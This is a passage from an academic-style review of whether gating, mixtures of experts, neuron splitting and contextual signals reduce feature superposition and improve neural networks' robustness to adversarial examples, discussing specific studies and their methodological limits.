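In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) identified the defence as gradient masking and circumvented it, along with twelve others. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they used PGD with 400 steps and an averaging technique to estimate the gradient better. Averaging over many nearby inputs, for instance, smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall slope. Xiao and colleagues had argued that attackers would not find a smooth approximation of the network accurate enough to be useful, but attackers do not need one if they can estimate the slope directly.

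The higher accuracy after adversarial training is also doubtful. If the attack used in training fails to find adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

This failure does not rule out gating, because this gate is unusually unstable. A robust gate needs a wide margin between the features it admits and those it blocks, so that a small change cannot swap them, but this gate's margin is often close to zero.

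### Mixtures of experts

The most widely used form of gating is the mixture of experts, which is common in large language models. A layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. In an ordinary network, every neuron uses computation on every input, so it is efficient for rare features to share neurons. In a mixture of experts, neurons for German text use no computation while the model processes French, so sharing them saves less.

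Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction in the kind of toy model Elhage and colleagues used. One network stored 100 features in a single layer of 20 dimensions. Others divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The undivided network had the most features per dimension, while the mixtures stayed close to one feature per dimension. Features in different experts also cannot overlap, because each expert has its own space.

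The mixtures' loss in reconstructing the features was about 0.03 to 0.08 higher, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This result is consistent with the survey by Shi and colleagues, which found no method that reduces superposition at fixed capability.

The trend with the number of experts is less certain than the comparison with the undivided network. The measure of features per dimension divides by the number of experts active at once, which is correct only if the usage weights add up to that number. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the weights as renormalised, which would make them add up to 1. If they calculated the measure with those weights, it is too low by a factor of two for the 10-expert model and five for the 20-expert model. The 4-expert model is unaffected because it used one expert at a time.

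Evidence from full-sized language models is consistent with this. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. They trained probes that could read only a few neurons and found that single neurons identified concepts better in experts than in ordinary layers. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, also did better than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so total size does not explain the difference.

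However, the search procedure favours mixtures. Herbst and colleagues tried a probe on every expert in every layer and kept the best, which gave them many more chances to find a good neuron in the mixtures. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. This is a fair test of what an expert does in use, but it leaves out the router's mistakes. Neurons that respond to single concepts are also only indirect evidence of less overlap, since neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition.

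Both studies measured how the models represent features, but not how well they resist attacks. The router chooses experts based on the input, so an attacker could try to change the input to send a token to the wrong expert. Clean features inside each expert would not help if the token went to an expert that lacked the features needed to process it. Using several experts for each token might limit the damage, because one wrong choice would affect only part of the output.

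### Splitting neurons permanently

Another way to keep features apart is to permanently limit which inputs can share a neuron, which leaves no gate to attack. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) replaced each neuron with several sub-neurons, each receiving a different part of the original neuron's inputs. They also removed some of the smallest weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same.

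In the paper's main example, the input has 32 true-or-false variables, divided into eight clauses of four. The answer is "yes" if all four variables in at least one clause are true. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 88.7% when the splits were random and to 99.4% when they kept each clause together.

Random splits help because they make collisions rare. Two clauses collide in a neuron if the neuron receives all eight of their variables. Kong and colleagues calculate that randomly splitting each neuron into α parts reduces the expected number of collisions by a factor of about α^(2k − 1), where k is the number of variables in a clause. For two parts and four variables, that factor is 2⁷, or 128.

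But random splits can also break up clauses. Dividing each neuron's 32 inputs at random into equal halves leaves about 43% of clauses without any sub-neuron that receives all four of their variables (a calculation for this reference). This probably explains why random splits produced only about half of the possible improvement.

For real images, Kong and colleagues used the weights of a trained network to estimate which inputs belonged together, but splits based on these groups did only about as well as random ones. They concluded that having fewer collisions matters more than the exact grouping, and that their method had probably not found the true features. If so, a better method might still improve on random splits.

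The improvement was largest in networks with few neurons and shrank as the networks grew. Sub-neurons whose inputs overlapped generally did worse, so adding neurons was not enough by itself. Kong and colleagues also report that the neurons' weight vectors became less similar after splitting, but this is partly by construction, because sub-neurons with no shared inputs always have perpendicular weight vectors.

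Their main results concern ordinary accuracy and interference, not robustness. Splitting stops unrelated inputs from sharing a neuron, but the output still combines all the sub-neurons. An attacker can therefore change many of them slightly at once, and it is unclear how much splitting would reduce the combined effect.

### Context from the whole image

Image classifiers can also use the rest of the picture as context. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Gated Convolution*, calculated a gate from a coarse summary of a layer's input and used it to scale the weights of the filters that detect local patterns. The gate raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 77.5% with about 0.1% more parameters. Accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and places, rose from 29.4% to 31.5%. This is mildly reassuring, because a network that relied on typical backgrounds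 might have done worse. But the gate scales the weights by values between 0 and 1, so it may weaken unrelated features without blocking them. Ordinary accuracy also does not show whether an attacker could misuse the gate.

A study of motion vision shows more directly how context can both help and harm. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks could classify an approaching object as going to hit or miss the observer. Their attacks changed the texture on the object's surface. They compared a small network that received only local patches with a version that also received an average over the whole scene.

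The scene average made the network more robust to flicker, noise added to the frames, and shot noise (random variation in the amount of light) in bright scenes. It made the network less robust to fog, shot noise in dim scenes, and adversarial textures. Garcia-Duran and colleagues suggest that the average helps when a disturbance covers the whole scene, but overwhelms the local signal when the object's own contrast is weak. The average was an additional input rather than a gate, but a gate computed from the whole scene could have the same weakness if the background affected it more than the object did.

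Context can also come from feedback, where later stages of a network influence earlier ones. Lin and colleagues note that it is still unclear how to build feedback into image classifiers effectively, and that one such design is harder to train and slower to run. The fly study tested a related process in RAFT, a network that repeatedly refines its estimate of the motion between two frames. RAFT was more resistant to attacks that used its own gradients when it ran 12 rounds of refinement instead of 1 or 6. It did no better against attacks that estimated its gradients from outside or were made using another network, and it did worse in fog. Gradient masking could produce this pattern. In versions of RAFT trained on the same coarse images as the fly model, refinement had little or no consistent effect. The study used only one trained network of each type, so some differences may be due to chance.

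The same study found a weakness that gating would not remove. In the fly model, adversarial textures reversed a simple measure of motion, the correlation between the brightness of neighbouring points at slightly different times. The researchers then designed textures, without using the network, to reverse this measure, and the model's estimated probability of a hit fell to about 0.3. When they strengthened the measure instead, the estimate stayed above 0.8. Gating can keep irrelevant features from interfering, but the model needs this motion signal for its task, so a gate would have to let it through even when a texture has reversed it.
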